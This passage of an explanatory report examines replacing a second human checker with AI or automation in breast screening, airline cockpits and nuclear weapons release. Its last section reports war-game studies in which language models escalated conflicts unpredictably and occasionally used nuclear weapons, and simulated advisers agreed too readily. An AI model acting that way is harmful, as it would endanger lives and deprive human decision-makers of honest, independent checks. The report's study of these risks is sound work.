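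Those 20 are a minimum, because the study could not count tumours that the software and both radiologists had missed. The radiologists were also not a fully independent test of the tag, since many had seen it. For more than half of all women, the arrangement would replace two people with one machine, and a fault in the software could then affect thousands of all-clears before anybody noticed.

Some evidence suggests that people and AI miss different cancers, which is an argument for keeping one of each. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* examined 26 cancers on which the two had disagreed. The cancers missed by the AI had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those missed by people. The sample is too small to estimate an error correlation, but if the difference is real, a person and an AI system would catch more of each other's misses than two similar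 readers would.

### Objections from the clinic

MASAI used one type of mammography machine, one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists, and its researchers accept that the results need to be confirmed in other countries. PRAIM addresses some of these limits, because its images came from machines by five manufacturers and it did not exclude radiologists for lack of experience. But it used different software in a different role, so it is stronger evidence for AI assistance in general than for MASAI's rule for reducing the number of readers.

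The software's sensitivity can depend on the make of the mammography machine. In London, the AI arm's sensitivity was 5.7 percentage points lower than the human arm's on images from Siemens machines, which had supplied only 0.9% of the software's training images. That estimate rests on 35 cancers, but Siemens makes 16% of the machines in the NHS programme. The software also can't read some women's mammograms, for instance those of women with implants. The Google system excluded 8.7% of women and the one in Grampian about 10%, so a programme would need to keep enough staff to double-read their mammograms.

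A software update to an X-ray machine alters its images, which can change how an AI system performs even after it has passed a trial. Warren and colleagues cite a case of this, and De Vries and colleagues froze all changes to the Grampian machines during their study to prevent it. The AI still flagged 14.6% of women for recall, compared with 13.0% in earlier tests at the same site, possibly because of an update before the study. The vendor had recommended recalibration, but there was no time for it. When Google's system ran in the background at 12 NHS sites, researchers also found that they needed to adjust its threshold.

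The AI also changes with software updates. A later version of the software that MASAI appears to have used gave its top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1%. Under MASAI's triage rule, that would halve the share of these cancers that only one person reads. For interval cancers, the share receiving the top score was about 45% with either version. PRAIM allowed three updates to its AI models during the study, as a hospital would, and still found a benefit on average. But that average doesn't guarantee that the next version will be as good, so programmes would have to monitor each version after installing it.

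Deskilling, the loss of ability through lack of practice, is harder to assess. MASAI enrolled women for only 20 months, and most of its radiologists had learned to read mammograms without AI. A trainee in a programme that removes 44% of readings would see fewer images, often with the software's result attached. She would also have fewer chances to learn from colleagues who disagreed with her, and any loss of skill might not become apparent until the software failed.

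How a programme uses the software could limit the damage. In PRAIM, a radiologist must decide before she sees a safety-net alert, so she keeps practising that judgement. Under triage, a higher share of the images that still get two readers show cancer, which may make each image more instructive. Eisemann and colleagues note that their radiologists were still learning to use the software and might behave differently once they were familiar with it. To check for this, a programme could have each radiologist read a random sample of mammograms without AI every year, and compare the cancers she missed with those she missed in earlier years.

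## Flight simulators and safety assessments: removing the second pilot

The evidence on removing a pilot comes from simulators, accident records and safety assessments, because no airline could compare one pilot with two on passenger flights. The samples are far smaller than in breast screening, where researchers could compare one reader with two on tens of thousands of women because people still decided every recall.

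### How two pilots divide the work

On each flight, one pilot, called the pilot flying, controls the aircraft's path, usually by entering settings into the autopilot. The other, called the pilot monitoring, typically talks to air traffic control, reads out checklists, and watches both the instruments and the pilot flying. Either the captain or the co-pilot can be the pilot flying, but the captain stays in command.

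Cross-checking means each pilot confirms what the other does. If a controller clears the aircraft to climb, the pilot flying sets the new altitude and the pilot monitoring compares it with the clearance. Before they shut down a failed engine, both pilots confirm they have the right one. For bigger decisions, several airlines use a routine called FORDEC, in which the crew go through the facts, the options, and the risks and benefits before they decide, act and check the result. Most of these checks are primed, because each pilot sees what the other has done. But the pilot monitoring usually heard the clearance too, so she has her own source to check the altitude against.

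Software already does some of this work. The autopilot holds a course, and the warning system reports a failure and lists the steps to take. Engineers wrote the rules for this conventional automation, so they can trace why it responded as it did. A machine-learning system derives its behaviour from examples, and its response to a situation unlike them is harder to predict. The European and NASA simulator studies used cockpits with conventional automation and tested the loss of a second pilot, not an AI replacement for one.

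### One pilot in cruise, or one for the whole flight

Like the US rule, European rules require two pilots on large airliners. Manufacturers have approached the EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) with two proposals to reduce that number. Under extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), one pilot flies alone during part of the cruise while the other rests. Under single-pilot operations (SiPO), one pilot flies from take-off to landing.

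Pilots already spend some time effectively alone. Hilditch et al. (2020) found that pilots took "controlled rest", a short nap on the flight deck, on 46% of 239 flights at a long-haul airline. The planned eMCO rest is much longer, according to the *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025).

| Arrangement | Pilots on duty | Length | When the other pilot can take control |
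|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operations | Two | Whole flight | At once |
| Controlled rest | One | Nap of up to 45 minutes | After 20 minutes' recovery and a briefing |
| eMCO | One | 120–150 minutes | After waking, recovery and a briefing |
| SiPO | One | Whole flight | There is no other pilot in the cockpit |

An eMCO rest could begin only if the autopilot was engaged and there was no failure or forecast problem that would require both pilots. If something went wrong, the pilot flying would end the rest and call the other one back.

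Single-pilot operations (SiPO) need a substitute for the second pilot. *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) describes three candidates: a trained crew member such as a flight attendant, more automation, or an operator on the ground. A ground operator could reduce staffing only by watching several flights instead of staying with one throughout. That operator would depend on a secure radio link and might have to take over during an unfamiliar emergency.

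### Nine crews in an A350 simulator

EASA commissioned a study of both proposals from a consortium led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR). The consortium delivered its final reports in June 2025. The researchers reviewed the literature, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots and ran two simulator experiments. They then went through the situations a crew might face, from a fuel leak to a hijacking, and asked what would change if one pilot were asleep.

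In the larger experiment, nine crews each flew two scenarios in an Airbus A350 simulator (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025, *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*). The captain left the cockpit, and the other pilot, usually a senior first officer, flew alone. For the first 15 minutes after being called back, the captain could only observe and receive a briefing, to allow for sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking.

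In one scenario, a passenger fell ill, lost consciousness, recovered and then became critically ill. Meanwhile, crosswinds closed Lisbon, the most likely diversion airport. Four pilots called the captain after the cabin crew's first or second report. The other five waited until a doctor on board wanted an immediate landing, and three of them chose a diversion airport alone. One chose Lisbon because he had overlooked the closure, and the crew corrected this only when they went through the FORDEC decision procedure together. A second pilot does not always prevent this mistake. In another crew, the returning captain missed the same notice and at first chose Lisbon.

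In the other scenario, one hydraulic system overheated, and a second failed just as the captain returned. Under the instructions, the first alert was a reason to end the captain's rest, and all nine pilots ended it. They rated their mental workload while alone at a median of 7.9 out of 10, compared with 3.0 in the medical scenario. Individual ratings ranged from 0 to 10.

With the captain away, a pilot could decide without a cross-check or lose time waiting for one. In six of the 18 runs, the pilot flying chose to divert before the captain was back in his seat, and crews later changed two of those decisions. The study's summary gives eight and four, apparently because it also counts decisions made during the captain's recovery. Another pilot, whose aircraft had lost both hydraulic systems, flew on towards Iceland while he waited for his captain, which reduced his options in Britain. One participant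 said the lack of double-checking slowed decisions and was bad for safety.

The captains often didn't wait either. In 11 of the 18 runs, they entered data or joined in decisions before their 15 minutes were up. This did no harm because they had spent their "rest" in a briefing room or at a coffee bar. But a captain who had really been asleep might also start early, and people are poor judges of their own sleep inertia.

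Ending a rest early would also disrupt later rest periods, and if the schedule depended on those, the aircraft might have to divert for that reason alone. Some pilots said this pressure would make them wait longer before calling the captain. The crews also expected more experienced pilots to call later, so an airline that put its most capable co-pilots in charge might find them the slowest to ask for a second opinion.

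None of the crews flew these scenarios with both pilots present throughout, so the experiment can't measure how much the captain's absence worsened performance. Rutten and colleagues present it as a search for hazards, not an estimate of how often they would occur.

### Waking up to an engine fire

In the smaller experiment, described in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of Sleep Inertia" and Task 6*, Rutten, Fischer and colleagues (2025) brought crews to an A320 simulator at three in the morning, let the resting pilot sleep, and measured that pilot's brain activity. They planned for ten crews to come twice each, but recruitment was difficult and only five came, once each.

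Two crews completed a rest period of two and a half hours, and the resting pilots slept for 99 minutes on average. The other three crews had to end the rest after 67 minutes because an airport closed, and an engine caught fire three minutes later. The crews with a pilot who had just woken completed the emergency steps about as quickly as the others. But in one of the three, the pilot who had been asleep did not think he was fit to act, so his captain handled the fire alone, which took more effort.

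A comparison of three crews with two is too small to establish that sleep inertia is harmless, and pilots practise a checklist for engine fires. The results for the pilot who stayed awake are more worrying. The final assessment reports high fatigue during the rest period in 80% of crews (four of five), and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. The early start may have contributed, but long-haul crews also fly at night.

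### Hazards without a solution

Pilot incapacitation was one of the main gaps. In a 1971 simulation, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a colleague had become subtly incapacitated. Rutten and colleagues want a monitoring system to match that, but found no instrument that could. Software can look for illogical inputs, but a pilot in cruise may make no inputs for long periods. A button that the pilot must press at intervals, like the dead-man's devices on trains, would be conventional automation and easy to understand, but might interrupt other work. A camera that detects drowsiness from the pilot's face would more likely use machine learning, and might not work with sunglasses or in poor light. Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but that is much longer than 90 seconds, and many cargo flights have no cabin crew.

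Partial incapacitation may be fairly common. In the project's survey, pilots reported noticing it in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. At that rate, it would affect one in 200 rest periods of 150 minutes. The figure is rough because the survey didn't define the term and some of the cases were probably just tiredness.

To assess SiPO, Rutten and colleagues cite American accident data from the 1980s. In 32 cases, a pilot became incapacitated on a charter or similar flight, and 32 people died, all in single-pilot operations. On scheduled airlines, the other pilot landed safely in all 51 cases. These figures probably exaggerate the difference, since a lone pilot who fainted and recovered might never appear in accident data. The comparison is also less relevant to eMCO, where the other pilot is asleep but still on board.

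After waking, that pilot can have sleep inertia (grogginess) for up to 35 minutes, and some emergencies allow far less time. After a rapid loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, a person typically has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. In that time, a sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand what had happened and put on an oxygen mask.

The researchers found no replacement for cross-checking either. Software might check some predictable tasks, but the pilot would have to check the rest of his work himself. The pilot who overlooked Lisbon's closure could have reviewed his decision alone and still not known about it. In the joint-miss formula, a self-check can have an error correlation close to 1.

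Even toilet breaks are a problem. Healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between visits on average, so many would need the toilet while flying alone during the other pilot's 150-minute rest period. If they had to leave before the other pilot was fully awake, nobody fit to fly would be at the controls.

### What "not demonstrated" means

Rutten and colleagues concluded that equivalent safety between eMCO and normal operations "can currently not be demonstrated". They found several significant problems that would have to be solved before SiPO could be equally safe.

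A manufacturer that wants to remove a pilot has the burden of proving that the flight remains as safe, and nobody has done so. Showing that eMCO is unsafe would require evidence that it causes or would cause more accidents, and these experiments were too small to provide it. The eMCO assessment relied mostly on expert judgement of each situation and had no numerical pass-or-fail margin like the one the MASAI mammography trial used for AI-supported screening.

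The researchers also had to assess equipment they hadn't seen. Manufacturers said that eMCO aircraft would have pilot monitoring and other aids but gave no details, so the researchers repeatedly say that they cannot estimate how well these would work. EASA therefore limits the conclusion to current cockpit designs, and a better cockpit could change it. However, the missing cross-check is an identified weakness as well as a gap in the evidence, and a larger study of the same cockpits would not remove it.

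### NASA's experiments

NASA had reached a similar position in *An Assessment of Reduced Crew and Single Pilot Operations in Commercial Transport Aircraft Operations* (2017), by Bailey, Kramer and colleagues. They worked with the US Federal Aviation Administration to compare different crew sizes in a motion simulator, both in normal flight and after system failures. Lone pilots had a significantly higher workload than two-pilot crews and significantly worse ratings for safety and performance. However, the pilots overcame the failures in every crew arrangement.

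Supporters of smaller crews can reasonably cite that last result, but it is weak evidence about rare disasters. Confirming that failures are very rare would take thousands of trials, as it does with software, and no simulator study of crews has included close to that many.

NASA researchers also tested separating the two pilots, as would happen if one worked from the ground. In 2014, Lachter and colleagues put the two members of a crew in separate rooms, where they could talk but not see each other. Pilots preferred to sit together, and separation sometimes left one unsure what the other had done. Unlike a pilot in the next seat, one on the ground can't see a hand move towards the wrong switch and may learn of the mistake only from its effect.

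### The manufacturers' case and the unions' case

Manufacturers argue that cruise is the quietest part of a flight and that automation already handles most of it. Long flights carry extra pilots so that crew members can take turns resting. Under eMCO, two pilots could cover the whole flight by taking turns to rest, and the resting pilot would still be on board for emergencies. According to Rutten and colleagues' summary of a 2022 presentation, Airbus aimed to manage incapacitation and drowsiness, reduce workload and the risk of error, and improve support after failures, while preserving the pilot's role. Some of these improvements could also make flights with two alert pilots safer.

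Pilots also already fly some smaller aircraft alone. European rules allow this for certain small jets and turboprops, some with up to 19 seats. But regulators accept a lower level of safety for small aircraft, partly because fewer people would die in a crash.

Pilot unions, including the Air Line Pilots Association in North America and the European Cockpit Association, want at least two pilots at the controls throughout the flight. They see the second pilot as part of normal operations rather than a spare for emergencies, because each pilot catches the other's mistakes, shares the work when something fails and may understand the situation differently. They also see eMCO as a step towards SiPO and believe its main purpose is to save money.

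According to the European assessment, there would be no economic benefit unless regulators relaxed the limits on flight time, and it found no sign that they plan to. Under the current limits, airlines would pay for new systems and training but still need extra pilots on the longest flights. If regulators relaxed the limits, two pilots would work longer shifts that depended on uninterrupted rest, and they would feel more pressure not to wake each other.

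EASA has decided to develop and assess new cockpit technology in two-pilot operations first. In the longer term, it envisages a "smart cockpit" that reduces workload, monitors the crew's alertness and performance, and includes some protection against security threats. It would consider new ways of flying only if experience with two pilots shows a safety benefit. The agency hasn't formally dropped eMCO, though. As of June 2026, the stated aim of its rulemaking task was still a framework for introducing eMCO safely.

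Starting with two pilots makes sense because it lets an airline collect evidence, much as the Scottish mammography study ran AI alongside two human readers. The airline could count how often the monitoring system detected a drowsy pilot before the other pilot did, and how often it missed one. But pilots who knew that the system was monitoring them might watch each other less, since automation bias persists in two-person crews.

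### Germanwings 9525

The simulator studies assumed that every pilot wanted to land safely. On 24 March 2015, a Germanwings captain left the cockpit of an Airbus A320 flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. His co-pilot locked the door, set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet and flew into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. French investigators found that the co-pilot had hidden his mental illness from the airline. He had also rehearsed on the previous flight by briefly selecting the same altitude while he was alone in the cockpit.

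The autopilot worked correctly by following the setting. Like a payment checker that follows every instruction, it offered no protection against a person who meant harm. The reinforced door, which airlines had adopted to stop hijackers, locked out the only person on board who could have taken over.

Within days, EASA recommended that two crew members, at least one of them a pilot, be in the cockpit at all times, so a flight attendant would come in when a pilot went to the toilet. In 2016 the agency let airlines decide based on their own risk assessments, and the Lufthansa group, which owned Germanwings, dropped the rule in 2017. Critics had argued that the rule gave hijackers more opportunity by keeping the door open for longer, and that it let more people into the cockpit.

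A flight attendant is also a limited substitute for a pilot. Most aren't trained to notice a wrong autopilot setting, so they would fall short of the US Air Force's standard for a second person. But an attendant could open the door, which might have been enough to prevent the crash of flight 9525.

Under eMCO, one pilot would be alone in the cockpit for up to two and a half hours, perhaps while the other slept outside it. The security scenario in the European assessment covers bombs, hijackers and unruly passengers, but not a pilot who intends to crash. A system that monitored pilots for illness or drowsiness probably would not have raised an alarm about the Germanwings co-pilot, who was awake and in control. To stop him, software would have had to reject his altitude setting and prevent him from overriding it.

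### Überlingen and the question of precedence

Software with that authority would sometimes be wrong, so crews and designers need to know in advance whose order prevails. Aviation had not fully settled this on the night of 1 July 2002, when a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL Boeing 757 freighter were converging at the same altitude over Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich noticed late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, the collision-avoidance systems (TCAS) on the two aircraft issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. They collided less than a minute later, killing all 71 people on board.

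TCAS is conventional automation. The two aircraft's units communicate so that one advises a climb and the other a descent, which works only if neither crew does the opposite. German investigators found that the international rules, the manufacturer's guidance and the airlines' instructions on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. When the Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out that TCAS was advising a climb, a senior pilot replied that the controller was sending them down. The cross-check had found the conflict, but the crew had no clear rule for resolving it.

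The controller was alone because his colleague was resting, a night-time practice that the Swiss air traffic company had tolerated for years. He was covering two workstations, and maintenance had disabled part of his own warning system. Like eMCO, the arrangement depended on the workload staying low during a normally quiet period.

In 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization made it explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even when it conflicts with a controller's. This made sense because TCAS had one narrow task, acted on the relative positions of the two aircraft and coordinated their responses. The controller didn't know what TCAS had advised. The European researchers assume that eMCO aircraft would fly TCAS manoeuvres automatically, leaving the pilot to monitor them.

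That rule is hard to extend to decisions with more than one reasonable answer. Several pilots in the A350 experiment wanted software that would suggest a diversion airport, as a second opinion while the captain was away. Engineers could build it with fixed rules about runway length and weather, or train a machine-learning system on past diversions. Either kind might miss something the pilot knew, such as the quality of the local hospital, and the reason would be harder to find with a trained system. If the pilot could overrule the software, it would be an adviser, with the weaknesses that the CORA experiment showed in physicians. Letting it overrule the pilot would require far better evidence than anyone has for such software. The decision also cannot wait for a third person, as a payment can, because a crew with failing hydraulics has to choose a runway while the fuel runs down.

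## Doctrine, accidents and war games: weapons release

Governments cannot test nuclear launch procedures on real launches the way hospitals tested AI on real mammograms, so the evidence on weapons comes from doctrine, a few accidents and experiments with invented crises. Decision-makers can also have less time than pilots do in most cockpit emergencies. Experts estimate that a US president would have less than ten minutes to respond to a warning of incoming missiles.

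### From warning to launch

In Knight-Boyle's account of the American procedure, satellites detect the heat of a missile launch almost at once, and their data go to the joint US–Canadian warning command, the Pentagon's command centre and Strategic Command, which is responsible for US nuclear forces. Warning teams then judge how confident they are that an attack is under way. About ten minutes after the launch, ground radars can pick up the missiles in flight. The military compares the satellites' infrared data with the radar data because the two rely on different physical principles and so are less likely to be wrong together. But the president may decide before the radar data arrive.

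The decision itself needs only one person. Military commanders and civilian advisers would normally brief the president in an emergency conference, but he doesn't have to consult them, and their objections don't limit his authority. He can choose a prepared strike option, ask planners for a new one, or wait. He proves his identity to the command centre with a code from a card that he or a military aide carries.

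Two-person control applies again once the president has given the order. The command centre converts it into a coded message of about 150 characters, which it can send within a minute. Launch crews take a sealed card from a safe and compare its codes with those in the message. Land-based missiles can leave their silos as little as two minutes after the crews receive the order, and nobody can recall them.

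| Stage | Who acts | Are two people required? |
|---|---|---|
| Custody of weapons | Certified personnel | Yes, in every no-lone zone |
| Warning | Warning teams, with satellites and radars | Several people take part, but none has a veto |
| Decision | The president | No |
| Confirming the president's identity | The command centre | It checks who he is, not what he has decided |
| Authenticating the order | Launch crews | Yes |
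| Launch from silos | Two officers in each crew, and votes from two crews | Yes |
| Launch from a submarine | Reportedly the captain and three other officers | Yes |

The checks after the decision mainly establish that the order is genuine. The procedure does not require a launch crew to judge whether the warning that led to the order was correct. The barcode scanner in the insulin case had the same limit.

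Officers may question an order that comes without any sign of an attack. Robert Kehler, a retired general who led Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that whoever received such an order should ask the president for more information. Service members must also refuse an illegal order. These checks could slow a reckless president, but they depend on an officer's willingness to challenge the commander-in-chief. They would probably be weakest during an apparent attack, when there is little time for questions.

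In *Foreign Affairs* in 2018, Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed requiring the defence secretary to certify that an order for a first strike was valid, and the attorney general to certify that it was legal, before the strike could go ahead. The United States has not adopted the idea, so two-person control applies to almost every step in handling its nuclear weapons but not to the decision to use them.

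### Why a human in the loop is a weaker promise

Governments that worry about AI in this chain usually promise to keep a human in the loop. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* cites a 2012 Pentagon definition that requires a human operator to select specific targets and authorise the weapon to engage them. With a human "on the loop", the weapon can act without approval, but a person can stop it.

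Suppose the Air Force replaced one officer in each missile crew with an AI system that authenticated the launch order and turned the second key electronically. This would satisfy the promise to keep a human in the loop, because the missiles couldn't launch without the remaining officer. But if she could deceive or reconfigure the system, she could misuse her key without a human accomplice, which the two-person concept was designed to prevent.

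The promise also doesn't specify what the person must examine, for how long, or whether the person has any information apart from the machine's output. The Air Force's two-person concept at least requires each team member to be able to detect an incorrect act.

The existing system already meets the promise of a human in the loop at the decision stage, because the president decides whether to launch. Keeping him in that role is worthwhile because it rules out an automated launch decision, but it doesn't require a second person to agree.

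### What governments have promised

None of the main commitments requires two people, and they differ in how much of the chain they cover.

| Commitment | What must remain human |
|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | A human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
| Joint US–China statement, November 2024 | Control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
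| US defence act for fiscal year 2025 | Positive human actions in executing the president's decisions |
| UN General Assembly resolution, December 2025 | Control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems |
| US report to the nuclear non-proliferation conference, May 2026 | A human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions |

The statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping covers only the decision. Letting an AI system assess warning data without human review would be hard to reconcile with either US human-in-the-loop pledge, but it wouldn't clearly breach the statement with China. The 2026 US wording adds "in all cases" but drops the reference to all critical actions. Without an agreed definition, outsiders can't tell whether it is broader or looser than the 2022 version.

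The UN vote showed that the consensus had limits. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 118 countries voted for the resolution, nine voted against and 44 abstained. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, although in 2022 they had jointly pledged to maintain human control over actions critical to nuclear decisions. Russia and North Korea also voted against it. The opposition may be partly because the resolution goes further than the pledges, urging nuclear states to publish policies showing how they will keep entire command systems under human control.

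India told a UN committee in October 2026 that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). At a conference in December, 75 states committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called for these weapons to remain fully under human control. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, as ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026) reports.

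Congress may write part of the American policy into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that would bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. A separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would ban AI from nuclear targeting, but the draft defence bill would not, so an AI system could still help prepare the options from which the president chooses.

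The draft has not become law. According to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight of the Department of Defense*, the House passed its own defence bill in July 2026, but Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version that month to protest the war with Iran. In mid-November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) still listed the bill among Congress's unfinished business.

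### How AI could weaken the rule without joining it

An AI system can affect a launch without holding a key or a vote. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warned that AI could give leaders false confidence in the information they use. Shanahan, a retired US lieutenant general, was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. He saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems, but considered its use in neighbouring systems, such as intelligence and surveillance, "all but certain".

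More recent accounts suggest that AI is closer to the chain than that. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) quotes the head of Strategic Command telling Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning are "now integral" to its mission and help interpret large amounts of data. Participants at a roundtable described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) said parts of nuclear command and control already use AI. Neither account establishes how much these systems influence warnings.

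Two sources of attack warning may stop being independent if the same AI system processes data from both. As an invented example, suppose that satellites wrongly indicate an attack in one of every 100 ambiguous events, and that radars do so equally often. If their errors are independent, both are wrong together once in 10,000 events. If the shared AI system raises the correlation between their errors to 0.3, both are wrong together about 31 times in 10,000. Shared processing could therefore undo much of the benefit of using two kinds of sensor, while the president would still hear that two sources agreed.

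People can lose their independence in the same way. An intelligence analyst and a military adviser may reach the same conclusion because both have read summaries by the same language model. Shanahan points out that leaders may not know that AI has shaped an assessment, and so can't allow for it. He wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in work that supports nuclear options.

The strike options themselves could have the same weakness. When Strategic Command prepares a new strike plan during a crisis, lawyers and planners at the command, in the defence secretary's office and on the Joint Staff all review it. If all three offices used the same model to save time, they might overlook the same mistake.

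Missile crews have some protection from this problem because each crew compares the message with a physical card from its own safe. If software compared the codes instead and showed both officers a green light, a single software fault could mislead them both, which engineers would call a common-cause failure. The officers would still have to turn their keys together, but neither would have separately confirmed the order.

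AI could also make warnings more reliable. It might detect launches more consistently than people do, or notice a pattern that a tired analyst missed. Some roundtable participants thought that better processing of surveillance data could reduce nuclear risk. That benefit would be easier to get safely if the AI added its own assessment and the warning teams could still see the original satellite and radar data.

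### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre near Moscow, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve far more missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radars showed nothing. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the heat of rocket engines.

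By Petrov's account, the system rated its alert at the highest level of reliability, so a confidence display would not have helped him. He caught the error because he had information from outside the satellite system, including a general idea of how a nuclear war would start. Software that merged the satellite and radar data into one score might have discounted the alarm, or it might have hidden the radar evidence that helped him reject it.

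This was not formal two-person control. Petrov had no authority to launch, and his superiors might also have rejected the warning if he had passed it on as genuine. The case is famous because it ended well, and much of the story depends on his own recollection. It shows that a person can correct a warning system, but one success can't show how often people would do so.

People cause false alarms too. Knight-Boyle recalls that in 2018 an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly warned the public of an incoming ballistic missile, and that 38 minutes passed before a text message corrected the warning. The agency responded by requiring two people to send such an alert.

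### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks objects in the sky and classifies them as aircraft or various types of missile. It can wait for an operator's approval or fire automatically. Like the collision-avoidance system at Überlingen, the 2003 version was conventional automation, not machine learning.

On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as an anti-radar missile. The battery's crew fired, believing they were defending themselves, and killed both airmen. A British inquiry found several causes. The system's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad, the aircraft's identification equipment had probably failed, and the battery lacked full communications with other units. The crew's training had also focused on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms.

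On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the system had reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre writes that the officer in charge had ordered the launchers made ready but had not ordered them to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once they were ready. The officer gave an order immediately before the launch, but she did not make the decision to fire, which a human in the loop is supposed to make.

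The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack, in which operators would have little time to examine each target. In Iraq, however, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Iraq fired few missiles. Nearly everything in the sky was friendly, so even a low rate of misclassification was dangerous.

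More than one person works in a Patriot control station, but they see the same tracks and classifications. A second operator might notice that an object was not moving like a missile, but would add very little if both operators accepted the classification.

### Human review in Gaza

In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* published an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham into Lavender, an AI system that he said the Israeli military had used to identify suspected militants in Gaza. Six Israeli intelligence officers, speaking anonymously, told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people, and that officers knew it was wrong in about 10% of cases. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

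The Israeli military denied this account. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the requirements of international law and Israeli directives.

If the officers' account is accurate, the review could have caught very few of Lavender's errors. Checking that a target was male would reveal a mistake if the system had marked a woman, but not if it had marked a male civilian with a similar name or an old phone. The reviewer would formally be in the loop, but the miss rate for most errors would be close to 100%.

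Public evidence doesn't settle the dispute. Outsiders can't verify the officers' accounts, which mainly concerned the early part of the war and may not describe every unit. But a rule requiring independent examination doesn't prove that analysts followed it, and nurses in Sydney rarely followed a similar one.

The US Senate's draft bill would require the military to let people supervise and stop an autonomous weapon, and to keep records of how it selected its targets. Those records could help investigators reconstruct a mistake. A record of how long someone looked at a target would be less useful, since viewing times didn't reveal the problem in the circuit-board experiment.

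Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not clearly define the phrase. In May 2026, the defence undersecretary for research, Emil Michael, told senators that the policy "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. He cited threats from adversaries and lessons from the war with Iran, so an update might not make human review stricter.

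International rules are also unsettled. The United States and China declined to sign a non-binding declaration on military AI in February 2026, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026). Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* says the declaration affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged clear chains of command. In September, nearly 130 countries agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, which Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

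### What people do with military advice from AI

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested automation bias by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants gave an initial answer. Some then received advice described as coming from a human analyst or an AI system, and could change their answer.

People who knew the least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little more were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people with greater knowledge. The difficulty of the task, participants' own confidence and the description of the adviser's competence also influenced them.

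Training military operators to understand AI seems sensible, but a short course may not be enough, since wrong advice from ChatGPT still misled AI-trained physicians. Horowitz and Kahn's participants were members of the public making decisions in an online survey. They faced no danger, had no military chain of command and did not work in pairs. The experiment is good evidence that trust in AI doesn't rise or fall steadily with knowledge, but it doesn't show how often a missile crew would accept a false warning.

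### Language models in war games

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five language models act as the leaders of imaginary countries. All five tended to escalate conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. One of the most aggressive was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, which would not be a sensible choice of adviser.

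Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts' but differed significantly on particular actions. When a model simulated a discussion among several team members, the simulated members tended to agree too easily. That would be a serious flaw in a checker, which offers no protection if it never disagrees.

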